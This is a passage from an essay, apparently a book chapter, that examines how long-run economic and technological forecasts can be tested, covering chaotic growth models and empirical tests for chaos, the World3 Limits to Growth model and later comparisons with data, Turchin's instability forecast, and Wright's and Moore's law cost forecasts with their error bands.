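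Hoggard's claim could be tested on crows without waiting centuries. He argues that New Caledonian crows have gone through the same stages as the great apes, progressing beyond tool use to toolmaking. If so, the time between parental care and tool use in their ancestry should be 4.669 times the time between tool use and toolmaking. He didn't use those dates to build his series. They would be difficult to estimate, but the prediction could clearly turn out to be false.

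New archaeological finds could also count against Hoggard's claim. He writes that stone tools about 3 million years old from a site called Lomekwi 3 would be "a problem for this paper" if they are genuine. He doubts they are, partly because capuchin monkeys in Brazil produce similar flakes by accident. Gärdenfors and Högberg, who date the site to 3.3 million years ago, accept that its makers flaked stone on purpose. But they say the method was simpler than the Oldowan one, which they think had to be taught by demonstration. Whether Lomekwi contradicts the cascade therefore depends on whether the milestone is the first stone tool or the first teaching by demonstration, and Hoggard's table treats the two as one event.

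## Chaotic growth models and the search for chaos in economic data

Hoggard's theory has no observed oscillation to test for chaos, but economists do have records of economic fluctuations. In the early 1980s the economist Richard Day showed that ordinary growth equations can behave chaotically, and others then looked for chaos in the data.

Day came across chaos in the early 1960s, long before he had a name for it. In *Dynamical Systems Theory and Complicated Economic Behavior* (Day 1982), he recalls analysing a model in which firms could spend only what they had earned in the previous period. The simulations were so irregular that they puzzled him, and he dropped the problem after finding the first few bifurcations. In 1978 a mathematician pointed him to Lorenz's papers, where he recognised the equation from his own model.

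### A growth equation with a lag and a drag

Day's best-known growth model appeared in his article "Irregular Growth Cycles" (1982). Its simplest version follows capital per worker, k, from one generation to the next. Capital causes pollution, which lowers output, and k = 1 is the level at which pollution stops production altogether. Output per worker is

A k (1 − k),

where A is the productivity of capital without pollution. People save a share s of output. The old capital wears out within a generation, so these savings make up all of the next generation's capital. If the workforce grows by a fraction n, capital per worker in the next generation is

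s A k (1 − k) / (1 + n).

This is the logistic map, May's equation for insect populations, with m = sA / (1 + n). *A necessary and sufficient condition for the existence of chaotic dynamics* (Uchiyama, 2023) shows that chaos can't occur without the pollution term.

In the table, A is 20 and the workforce grows by 25 per cent per generation, so m is 16 times the saving rate. Each economy starts at k = 0.5, and only the saving rate differs.

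| Saving rate | m | Capital per worker, generations 1 to 8 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 2.8 | 0.70, 0.59, 0.68, 0.61, 0.67, 0.62, 0.66, 0.63 | Settles at 0.64 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 0.80, 0.51, 0.80, 0.51, 0.80, 0.51, 0.80, 0.51 | Two-generation cycle |
| 21.9% | 3.5 | 0.88, 0.38, 0.83, 0.50, 0.88, 0.38, 0.83, 0.50 | Four-generation cycle |
| 23.75% | 3.8 | 0.95, 0.18, 0.56, 0.94, 0.23, 0.67, 0.84, 0.52 | Chaos |

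In the first economy, total output eventually grows steadily with the workforce. If the saving rate is six percentage points higher, output lurches between boom and collapse without any outside disturbance.

At a saving rate of 24 per cent, m is 3.84 and the economy settles into a three-generation cycle. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that a rule of this kind with a three-step cycle also has infinitely many chaotic paths. But Day and Pianigiani (1991) point out in *Statistical Dynamics and Economics* that near this value of m almost every starting point leads to the cycle, so a computer simulation would never show the chaos. Proving that a model contains chaos therefore doesn't establish that anyone would observe it.

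The chaos in Day's model also depends on strong assumptions. Cycles begin when m passes 3, where the steady level of capital is 0.67 and pollution destroys two-thirds of potential output. *Delay Differential Neoclassical Growth Model* (Matsumoto and Szidarovszky, 2018) gives a version in which capital wears out gradually. With yearly steps, a saving rate of 20 per cent, 5 per cent annual wear and a workforce growing by 2 per cent a year, cycles require that capital would produce more than ten times its own value every year without pollution, and that pollution destroys about 99 per cent of that output.

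The complicated fluctuations depend on the lag as much as on the pollution. Matsumoto and Szidarovszky show that if capital adjusts continuously and without delay, the economy always settles down, however harmful the pollution. Adding a fixed production delay can restore the fluctuations.

In *The Emergence of Chaos from Classical Economic Growth* (Day 1983), population responds to living standards, and erratic changes again arise without outside shocks. *Day's Malthusian Dynamics in Subsistence Economies* objects that the chaos disappears if population growth adjusts gradually instead of jumping with each change in living standards. This is a serious problem for a model of whole societies, because millions of families don't change their behaviour at the same moment. Day's models show that growth can be chaotic without shocks but give little reason to expect it.

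### What chaos predicts that random shocks do not

Economists usually explain irregular growth by random shocks to a stable economy. They often model this with a linear autoregression, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus a random shock. Standard statistics can fail to distinguish its output from chaos. *Distinguishing Random and Deterministic Systems* (Brock, 1985) cites a proof that some simple chaotic rules produce exactly the same correlations between successive values as a random process of this kind.

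Chaos and random shocks still lead to different predictions. Accurate measurements of a chaotic economy allow accurate forecasts one step ahead, but with random shocks, even a perfect model's forecast is off by the size of the next shock.

Chaos that comes from a few variables also produces a geometric pattern. If we plot each value in the last row of the table against the next, all the points lie on one curve, while random values would fill an area. The attractor is "low-dimensional", meaning a few numbers are enough to locate the system on it. The Lyapunov exponent must be positive, because small errors grow.

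### How many observations the tests need

The correlation dimension measures the geometric trace of chaos. An analyst treats every run of, say, five successive values as a point in five-dimensional space and counts the pairs of points closer together than some distance. Halving that distance divides the count by 2 if the points lie along a line, by 4 if they lie on a surface, and by 2^D if they fill D dimensions. The analyst then repeats the procedure with longer runs. The measured dimension keeps rising with the length of the run for random data, but levels off for low-dimensional chaos.

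This procedure needs many close pairs. Cutting the distance tenfold leaves only about one pair in 10^D, and N observations give roughly N²/2 pairs. The estimated D therefore can't be much above 2 log₁₀ N, a limit that Eckmann and Ruelle (1992) derive in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*. An estimate close to this limit may reflect how short the record is. Smith (1988), in *Intrinsic limits on dimension calculations*, calculates the minimum number of points needed for a given dimension and accuracy.

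A Lyapunov exponent can be estimated by finding two moments when the system was in nearly the same state and measuring how fast the paths that followed moved apart. This requires close matches for each particular moment, so the number of observations, N, must be at least about 10^D, where D is the dimension. Measuring the dimension itself requires only close pairs somewhere in the data, and about 10^(D/2) observations, the square root of that number, are enough.

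The table applies both limits to series of different lengths. They are best cases, for evenly spaced data without noise.

| Series | Observations | Highest dimension measurable | Highest dimension for a Lyapunov estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's world output since 10,000 BCE | 36 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Yearly American productivity, 1890–2014 | 125 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Any yearly series from 1800 to 2025 | 226 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
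| Long macroeconomic series | 800 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Laboratory experiment | 10,000 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Roodman's series doesn't meet even these limits, because its figures are unevenly spaced. Brock says typical records in natural science have 10,000 to 30,000 observations. LeBaron (1994), in *Chaos and Nonlinear Forecastability in Economics and Finance*, says most macroeconomic series have 100 to 800. A yearly record of technology would have to cover 10,000 to 30,000 years to match the records in natural science. *Chaotic time series Part I*, a review of the methods, concludes that fields with annual data generally need better techniques to establish chaos with certainty.

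The Brock–Dechert–Scheinkman (BDS) test works with a few hundred observations because it tests only whether values are independent of earlier ones. Suppose one in ten pairs of values lies within some small distance of each other. If the values are independent, the values that follow a close pair will also be that close one time in ten, so 1 per cent of pairs should match for two steps running. If 3 per cent do, earlier values carry information about later ones.

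LeBaron stresses that the BDS test "is not a test for chaos". A linear pattern, a change in volatility or a drift in the data can all produce the extra matches. Analysts therefore usually fit the best linear model and test the residuals. Even then, *Very Fast and Correctly Sized Estimation of the Bds Statistic* finds in simulations that the test can mislead on small samples unless the analyst chooses its settings carefully.

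### From Brock and Sayers to the present

The economists William Brock and Chera Sayers published "Is the Business Cycle Characterized by Deterministic Chaos?" in 1988. Their first results, described in Brock's 1985 paper, came from 153 quarterly figures for American output from 1947 to early 1985. After removing the trend, they found a dimension of about 3.4, which looked like low-dimensional chaos.

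A colleague suggested that a well-fitting linear model might give the same dimension. Brock and Sayers simulated one with random shocks and the same number of observations, and its dimension was also about 3.4. They then subtracted the linear pattern from the real data. If a deterministic rule had produced the data, the remainder should have had the same dimension as before. Instead it was about 7.5, compared with about 9 for random numbers. They concluded that they couldn't reject a linear model with shocks.

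Positive Lyapunov estimates did not establish chaos either, because random numbers also produced them. In Brock's example, the yearly sunspot record, the estimated exponent fell from 0.64 to 0.16 when he followed neighbouring paths for nine years instead of one. Estimates for random numbers fell similarly, while those for data from a chaotic rule stayed near the correct value.

LeBaron's survey found little or no evidence of chaos in any economic series. The main exception in macroeconomics was William Barnett and Ping Chen's 1986 claim of chaos in an index of the American money supply. Critics replied in 1990 that the claim was premature, and a 1993 reanalysis by Barnett and Melvin Hinich still found unexplained nonlinearity but weakened the case for chaos. Another author reported low-dimensional chaos in monthly financial data, but LeBaron was sceptical because no convincing simulations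 supported the result.

Evidence of nonlinearity was much stronger than evidence of chaos. Several studies found that economies behave differently in recessions and expansions. In financial markets, large price movements tend to follow large ones, even though their direction is very hard to predict. Neither pattern requires chaos, since a system can respond nonlinearly to shocks and still settle down when they stop.

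LeBaron's own analysis of the New York Stock Exchange illustrates the difference. On his measure, a value above 1 means that small disturbances to trading volume and volatility can grow. The value was 0.87 for the market as a whole, but 3.85 on days when volume and volatility were both low. So the market could amplify shocks at quiet times without being chaotic overall.

Recent work has not produced widely convincing evidence of chaos in economic data. *Topological characterisation of a chaotic attractor with an additional branch* (2025) obtains a chaotic attractor from a model built on several French economic series. This shows chaos in the fitted equations, but the model would need to forecast data left out of the fit better than a linear model does to provide evidence of chaos in the French economy. *Regime Discovery and Intra-Regime Return Dynamics in Global Equity Markets* (2026) applies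 the BDS test to share returns and treats a rejection only as a sign of nonlinear dependence.

Theorists continue to find chaos in models. In *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), a simulated economy of firms can collapse, reach equilibrium or fluctuate forever, sometimes chaotically, depending on how strongly firms react to imbalances and how quickly goods perish. Chaos is therefore a possible cause of business cycles, but the result does not test whether it is the actual cause.

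### Absent or hidden?

One reading of this record is that chaos is absent, or at least too weak or complicated to matter to a forecaster. The best evidence for this reading comes from forecasting. LeBaron cites two studies from 1993 in which nonlinear methods hardly improved out-of-sample predictions of macroeconomic data. If the data contained low-dimensional chaos, those methods should have had an advantage over short periods.

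LeBaron also argues that detectable chaos in financial prices would be too profitable to last. A trader who knew only whether the pound would rise or fall against the dollar each week between 1974 and 1992 would have earned about 68 per cent a year before costs. Measuring a Lyapunov exponent reliably would probably require short-term forecasts even better than that trader's, and traders would exploit them until the pattern faded. This argument is persuasive for currencies and shares, but it doesn't apply to total output or the pace of invention, which nobody can trade so easily.

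The other reading is that the economy is chaotic but the data are too short, noisy and aggregated to show it. Brock notes that adding up an economy may hide nonlinear behaviour in its parts. If a hundred unrelated industries each followed the logistic map at m = 4, their average would stay near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.035, and would look like noise. The combined system would have a hundred dimensions, and by the limit above, measuring that dimension would take about 10^50 observations.

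Rebuilding Macroeconomics, a British research initiative, argues for chaotic business cycles by comparing them with English weather, which alternates between sun and rain without outside shocks. The comparison is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but economists have no equations for an economy as secure as the equations for air, which meteorologists can test in other ways.

Both readings fit the failed searches, and the choice between them depends partly on what "chaos" means. The evidence counts against the idea that a simple rule with a few variables explains most of the movement in output. It is almost no help in judging whether there is chaos with dozens of variables, because nobody could distinguish that from chance in data of this length.

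### What chaos would mean for long-run forecasts

If random shocks cause the fluctuations, the forecast error depends on whether their effects last. Suppose each year's growth differs randomly from the trend by about 2 percentage points and the economy never makes up the difference. After a century, output will typically be about 20 per cent from its predicted level. If the economy instead returns to its trend, as in the linear model that Brock and Sayers fitted, the error stops growing. In both cases the forecaster still has to know the trend and can't infer it from the absence of chaos.

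If the fluctuations are chaotic, how many years ahead they can be predicted depends on the length of a step. In the logistic map at m = 4, an error of 1 per cent grows as large as the fluctuations themselves in about seven steps. That is seven years if each step is a year, but more than 160 years if each step is a generation.

The long-run trend can also be predictable when the fluctuations around it are chaotic. In the chaotic economy in the table, capital per worker eventually stays between 0.18 and 0.95, while the workforce grows by 25 per cent per generation. After a thousand years the workforce is about 7,500 times larger. A forecaster who assumed a middling value for capital per worker would misjudge total capital by a factor of at most 2.3, or less than 0.1 percentage points of average annual growth. She still couldn't predict whether a particular generation would see a boom or a collapse.

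Day similarly argued in *Complex Behavior in System Dynamics Models* (Day 1981) that the possibility of chaos is a reason to base policy on a system's general patterns of behaviour instead of its predicted levels. But those patterns are stable only while the rule that generates them stays the same, and Day and Pianigiani warn that real economies "do not hold still in the long run". In a forecast covering centuries, a change in the saving rate or in technology could matter more than any error in the starting point.

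"History is chaotic" is therefore a claim about a particular system, and failed forecasts can't establish it, because a wrong equation, a change in the rule or a large random shock would also cause them. Testing the claim requires a named variable, a time step and a Lyapunov exponent, followed by forecasts of data not used in the fit. If the claim is right, forecast errors should begin near the size of the measurement error and grow at roughly the rate given by the exponent until they level off. If the errors are already large one step ahead, and better measurements don't reduce them, that counts against the proposed chaotic model.

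## World3, the model behind The Limits to Growth

Day's growth models showed that pollution could make an economy collapse, but he didn't claim that it would. Ten years before his 1982 article, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a much larger model to study whether pollution and shortages would end growth in the real world. The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with humanity's long-term problems, commissioned the work. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to the general public and sold millions of copies. According to the Club of Rome's summary of the book, the earth probably can't support present rates of economic and population growth much beyond 2100, even with advanced technology.

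### Five stocks and the loops between them

The model, World3, simulates the years from 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as a single unit without countries. Its main stocks, meaning quantities that build up or run down over time, are:

- population
- industrial capital, such as factories and machines
- farmland
- non-renewable resources, with all fuels and minerals combined into one total
- persistent pollution, which spreads worldwide and lasts for decades

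Two feedback loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More capital produces more output, part of which is invested in new capital. Other loops work against growth. Pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives, and resources become more expensive to extract as they run down.

The resource loop is the one that ends growth in the model's best-known run. Let f be the share of industrial capital that extraction requires. World3 keeps f at 5 per cent until about half the original resources are gone, then raises it steeply. The MIT team based this curve on evidence such as the cost of American oil exploration. To see the effect, suppose that the remaining capital produces a third of its own value each year, that a third of this output goes into new capital, and that capital lasts 14 years. These three numbers are only illustrative. Capital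 then grows each year by

(1 − f)/9 − 1/14.

| Resources left | Share of capital used for extraction | Yearly growth of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5% | +3.4% |
| 30% | 50% | −1.6% |
| 25% | 60% | −2.7% |

Once extraction takes more than about 36 per cent of capital, the economy can no longer replace its machines as they wear out. If resource use keeps growing at its past rate of 4 per cent a year, resources fall from 50 to 30 per cent of the original stock in about nine years. The economy therefore goes from healthy growth to decline in less time than a machine lasts.

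Delays make the decline worse. In World3, pollution takes 20 years to cause harm. If emissions grow by 4 per cent a year, they will have more than doubled by the time today's emissions do. The economy can therefore grow past the level the environment can sustain, which is called overshoot. It must then decline, and it can fall below the level that was originally sustainable if it has damaged its farmland in the meantime.

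*Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) describes the model's "standard run", which keeps parameters at values consistent with 1900–1970. In this run, industrial output per person starts to fall around 2015 because extracting resources takes too much capital. Farms and hospitals then get less from industry, the death rate rises from about 2020, and the population falls by half a billion per decade from about 2030. Living standards fall to early twentieth-century levels.

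### Technology as an outside assumption

The MIT team tested better technology by changing the model's parameters. Simply having more resources helps surprisingly little. The team began with a stock that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows at a rate g, a supply of S years lasts only

ln(1 + gS) / g

years. With g at 4 per cent, the 250-year supply lasts about 60 years, and a supply ten times as large lasts about 115. In the run with twice the standard resources, the economy grows for longer and then collapses because of pollution.

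The 1972 "comprehensive technology" run combined practically unlimited resources, 75 per cent recycling of materials, doubled farm yields, worldwide access to birth control and a cut in pollution to a quarter of its 1970 value. The simulated world still collapsed late in the twenty-first century. A one-off improvement can't keep up with continuing growth. If the pollution cut applies to each unit of output, two doublings of output cancel it, which takes 35 years at 4 per cent growth.

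The result changes if technology keeps improving. If pollution per unit of output falls by 4 per cent a year while output grows by 4 per cent, total pollution stays almost constant. Later versions of World3 let technology respond to problems. The comprehensive technology run in the 30-year update by Meadows, Randers and Meadows assumes progress of 4 per cent a year. In that run, the cost of the technology eventually causes a moderate decline, but not a collapse. The only run without a decline, the "stabilised world", adds social changes such as two-child families and a deliberate limit on industrial output.

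Even in the later versions of World3, the modeller sets the speed of progress. A larger population adds to the demand for food and resources but doesn't produce more inventions. In Kremer's model it does, and no resources run out. These differences largely determine whether growth ends in collapse or in acceleration, and a good fit to past population figures can't show which set of assumptions is right. Roodman's simulation with slowly renewing resources combined both ideas, and its economy accelerated before it collapsed.

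Better technology can also make a collapse steeper. To represent advances such as fracking, Turner reran the model with extraction staying cheap until only about 10 per cent of resources were left. This postponed the collapse by one or two decades, but output then fell faster because so few resources remained.

### What the authors claimed to predict

The MIT team wrote that its graphs were predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". It wanted to learn which assumptions lead to which modes of behaviour, such as steady growth, levelling off, or overshoot and collapse. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) shows that many critics missed this. They said the book had predicted collapse by 2000, but the economy is still growing in that year in every run.

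The caution about dates was justified. In the 1970s, critics found that changing three industrial parameters by 10 per cent greatly altered the model's path. When Turner repeated the experiment, the model still collapsed, but only after industrial output per person had stayed level for decades. Even people sympathetic to the model disagree about its dates. *Human Population Collapse Ahead* (Bardi, 2026) puts the population peak in the 1972 standard run at 2050–2060, at least twenty years later than Turner does.

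A claim that growth leads to collapse under stated assumptions is a projection, like the conditional part of the 1960 population paper. Later events can refute only its assumptions, and one has already failed. The 1972 version of World3 assumed that birth rates would return to their earlier high levels if industrial output collapsed, but Bardi points out that births fell when the Soviet economy collapsed. Later versions changed how birth rates respond to industrial output.

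The extraction curve is also testable. Turner reasons that the share of capital used for extraction should roughly equal the energy used to obtain fuel divided by the energy in that fuel. For oil, he puts this at 5 to 10 per cent with about half the resource gone, close to World3's value. But this comparison tests only the flat part of the curve. The steep part implies that when 30 per cent of the oil is left, producers will have to use one unit of energy to obtain two. Nobody has observed anything like that for the world's oil supply as a whole.

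### Four comparisons with later data

In his 2008 paper, Turner compared eight variables from three of the 1972 runs (the standard run, comprehensive technology and the stabilised world) with data for 1970–2000. He treated gaps of up to 20 per cent in a variable's level, or 50 per cent in its rate of change, as within the uncertainty of the data. He also calculated each variable's typical gap over the whole period as a share of its average value. The standard run came closest to the data, with typical gaps below 20 per cent for every variable except the death rate.

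The table gives the standard run's errors in 2000. Positive numbers mean the run was higher than the data, or changing faster. The ranges reflect different estimates of the real values.

| Variable | Error in level | Error in rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 25% |
| Birth rate | 15% | −15% |
| Death rate | 40% | 70% |
| Food per person | −5% | −30% |
| Industrial output per person | 5% | 10% |
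| Services per person | −5 to 30% | 25 to 470% |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5% | 80 to 415% |
| Pollution | 15% | 80% |

The run's population figure was accurate partly because the errors in births and deaths offset each other. The last two rows matter most because resources and pollution end growth in World3. Both were changing at least 80 per cent faster in the run than in Turner's data. As with the 1960 population equation, the levels matched the data much better than the rates of change did.

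Turner's 2014 paper extended most of the data to 2010 and again found that the standard run was closest to them. But the result for remaining resources depended on how much fuel the earth originally held, which nobody knows. With a low estimate, the remaining resources matched the standard run, and with a high one they matched the comprehensive technology scenario.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, applied the same measures to ten variables, comparing data up to 2015–2020 with four runs from the 2004 version of the model. Counting ties, the comprehensive technology run was closest to the data on seven variables, double resources on six, the standard run on four and the stabilised world on three. Comprehensive technology ends in a moderate decline and double resources in a collapse, but Herrington notes that the two runs hardly diverge before 2020 and that a few more years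 of data could change the counts.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to adjust 35 of World3's parameters to reduce the average gap between the model and about fifty years of data on eight variables. They gave more weight to the more reliable data, and for five of the variables they compared yearly percentage changes instead of levels. The average gap was 0.332 for the standard run, 0.347 for the double-resources run and 0.272 after the adjustment. In the adjusted run, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

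This is a fit rather than a test, because Nebel and colleagues held back no data to check the result. Some of the new values are implausible. The share of working-age people who work rose to 102 per cent, and the delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116. The adjusted run fits food and human welfare worse than the standard run does. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model's relationships hold only while the economy is still growing.

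Bardi's 2026 preprint compares the UN's population projections with those of World3 and related models, which put the population peak between 2030 and 2060, at least two decades before the UN's date. He favours taking the earlier dates seriously but concludes that current evidence doesn't definitively support either approach.

### Why agreement during growth says little about collapse

All the runs share the same history up to 1970 and the same two growth loops. The limits have little effect at first. Extraction takes 5 per cent of capital whether 90 or 60 per cent of the resources remain, and pollution at the levels of the year 2000 shortens lives in World3 by only about 0.2 per cent. Data from this period therefore test the growth loops but provide almost no information about the limits, just as we can't estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve from early data.

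None of the four comparisons included a null model, such as a continuation of earlier trends. World population was growing by about 75 million a year in 1970, and assuming constant growth at that pace would have given a figure for 2000 only about 4 per cent too low. World3's almost perfect population figure is therefore weak evidence for its other equations. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), who also recalibrated the model, recognised that its assumptions about resources and pollution are hard to check with available data, so they concentrated on the growth variables.

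The turning points are more informative, and the first ones in Turner's reading of the standard run are now due.

| Standard run, as Turner reads it | Record so far |
|---|---|
| Industrial output per person falls from about 2015 | Slower growth but no visible turning point in the data that Nebel and colleagues used |
| Death rate rises from about 2020 | Rose in 2020 with the pandemic, then fell again |
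| Population falls from about 2030 | Still growing by about 0.8 per cent a year in 2026 |

This counts against the standard run's timing. It doesn't rule out a later collapse, which would fit the runs with more resources or better technology. To make that possibility testable, the model's defenders would have to choose one run now and say how late its turning points may be.

### Nordhaus's criticism and the modellers' reply

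Nordhaus, who later used official statistics to test for an economic singularity, was an early critic of this kind of model. His 1973 paper "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data" criticized *World Dynamics*, a 1971 book in which the engineer Jay Forrester described World3's simpler predecessor. Bardi considers the paper an attack on *The Limits to Growth* as well.

Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not estimated the relationships in his model from data. One relationship made population grow faster as people became richer, although population usually grows more slowly in rich countries. The model also left out technological progress and gave the economy no way to replace scarce resources with plentiful ones. Nordhaus found that reasonable changes to these assumptions could prevent the collapse.

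Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had taken single relationships out of context. Real countries differ in food supply, crowding and many other factors besides income, so a curve that shows the effect of income alone shouldn't match a plot of raw national data. They argued that the model can produce slower population growth at higher incomes when all its feedbacks operate together.

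The reply is right about how to test one part of a connected system. It is less convincing on technology, because the difference between the two comprehensive technology runs shows how much the results depend on the assumptions about technology. Events also supported Nordhaus on resources. Herrington writes that by about 1990 fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed, which is why the MIT team's later books paid more attention to the run with double resources.

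Other economists, including Robert Solow, complained that World3 has no prices. As a resource becomes scarce, its price should rise and encourage people to use less or find substitutes. Turner answers that the model's relationships already reflect how economies have responded to scarcity in the past. The economists' argument is strong for metals and fuels, which have owners who can charge for them, but weaker for pollution, because polluters often don't pay for the harm they cause.

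In an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus did credit the MIT team with building the first global model and with making explicit and quantitative what people had understood only as an impression.

### A feedback forecast with a date

In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Peter Turchin, a scientist who applies population models to history, forecast that political instability would rise in the United States and western Europe over the next ten years. His model multiplies three pressures: falling living standards for ordinary people, competition among too many would-be members of the elite, and weak government finances. If each rises by 30 per cent, their product more than doubles. The pressures also feed back on one another. For example, low wages enrich employers, which increases the number of people competing for elite positions.

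In 2020 Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against an international database of political events. They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. A calm decade would have contradicted the forecast, so this result is better evidence than a close fit to past data.

It is still only one success, and Turchin helped score his own forecast. He hadn't said how large the increase would be, so even a modest rise could have counted. He had also noticed that American political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so anyone could have predicted trouble around 2020 simply by adding fifty years, without modelling wages, elites or government debt.

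## Forecasts of technology costs and their measured errors

Turchin's forecast was tested only once, and a single outcome can't show how reliable a method is. Researchers have scored thousands of cost forecasts for technologies such as memory chips, solar panels and aluminium, so they can estimate how large the error in a new forecast is likely to be.

### Two laws of falling cost

Most of these forecasts extend one of two trends. The first takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that a technology's cost, after inflation, changes by a constant percentage each year:

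cost = c0 e^(μt).

Here c0 is the starting cost, t is the time in years, and μ is the drift, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by 9.5 per cent a year and halves in about seven years.

Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing in 1936, related cost to cumulative production x, the number of units ever made:

cost = c1 x^(−w).

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, a doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, a figure called the learning rate. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Under Wright's law, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law the cost falls at the same pace whatever anyone buys.

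Yet the two laws often give the same forecast, as the researcher Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = x0 e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

cost = c1 x0^(−w) e^(−wgt),

which is Moore's law with μ = −wg.

Suppose a battery costs $100, the learning rate is 20 per cent, and cumulative production has so far doubled every three years.

| Year | Moore's law | Wright's law, doubling every 3 years | Wright's law, doubling every 6 years from now on |
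|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 6 | $64 | $64 | $80 |
| 12 | $41 | $41 | $64 |
| 24 | $17 | $17 | $41 |

The forecasts differ only if the growth of production changes.

### Hindcasts for 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. The records covered 10 to 39 years. For each possible starting date, they fitted each law to the earlier data, forecast the cost in every later year, and measured the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

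Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The gap widened at longer horizons, where Moore's law was almost statistically rejected in favour of Wright's. A law based on annual instead of cumulative production did worse at short horizons, which suggests that experience matters as well as scale. But the differences between laws were only about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. For all the laws, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by roughly 0.025 a year, so the error grew at an increasing rate.

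Nordhaus proposed combining Wright's and Moore's laws in one equation. The equation fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Because it had an extra constant to adjust, it could fit chance variations in the past data that didn't recur.

Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so Sahal's argument explains why Moore's law and Wright's law performed so similarly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, and that Wright's law was only slightly better.

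### How error grows with the horizon

A forecast is more useful with an error band. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating cost as a random walk with drift:

1. Take the logarithm of cost, which turns a constant percentage change into a straight line.
2. Assume that each year the logarithm changes by the drift μ plus a random shock, whose standard deviation is K.
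3. Estimate μ as the average change over the past m years.
4. To forecast τ years ahead, start from the latest value and add τ times the estimated drift.

Shocks have permanent effects in this model. If a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels by 10 per cent, the model's forecasts for all later years rise by about 10 per cent. By contrast, an analyst who draws a trend line through the data assumes that the price will return to it.

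The forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, τ new shocks accumulate, and together they have a variance of K²τ. Second, past shocks distort the estimated drift. The average of m shocks has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast repeats this mistake in each of the τ years, which multiplies the variance by τ². The total is

variance of the error = K² (τ + τ²/m).

The table gives the typical error, the square root of this variance, as a multiple of K.

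| Years ahead | 5 years of past changes | 33 years of past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

The two sources of error are equally large when the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend.

The formula also lets researchers test forecasts for many technologies together. If they divide each error by the K estimated for that technology and by √(τ + τ²/m), the results should all follow the same Student's t distribution, which is bell-shaped with fatter tails than the normal curve. Researchers can then pool the scaled errors from, for example, a three-year forecast for memory chips and a fifteen-year forecast for beer.

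Farmer and Lafond tested cost forecasts for 53 technologies against historical data. They based each forecast on only the previous five yearly changes, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as their model predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attributed this to momentum, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. To account for it, they let a fraction θ of each year's shock recur the following year. With θ = 0.63, the predicted distribution of errors matched the actual one well enough to pass a test against simulated data.

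The model matches the errors partly because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to reproduce them. Estimates of θ from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, a value the test rejected. The larger value they chose may compensate for some other fault in the model. Still, a single value of θ matched the errors at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years, which would be unlikely if the model were badly wrong.

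### A solar forecast from 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 years of past changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. With momentum included, the variance of the error is

K² [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

For 2025, τ is 12. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.2), or $0.25 per watt in 2013 dollars. The variance is 0.67, so the standard deviation is 0.82 on the logarithmic scale. Two standard deviations correspond to a factor of 5.1 in either direction, so the 95 per cent range is $0.05 to $1.27.

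The solar industry's annual technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026), puts the average price at the end of 2025 at $0.09 per watt, or about $0.065 in 2013 dollars. That is within the forecast range, but only at about the 5th percentile. The central forecast was nearly four times the actual price, because prices fell by about 19 per cent a year instead of the predicted 10. Without the correction for momentum, the lower end of the range would have been $0.07, and the forecast would have failed because the actual price was below that.

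The comparison is rough because the 2013 and 2025 figures come from different price series. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources to cover the years since 1975. Prices can also fall faster than production costs. Factories could have made about 1,460 gigawatts of panels in 2025, but manufacturers shipped only 706, and ITRPV attributes part of the steep price drop in 2024 to overcapacity.

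### Energy costs since 2022

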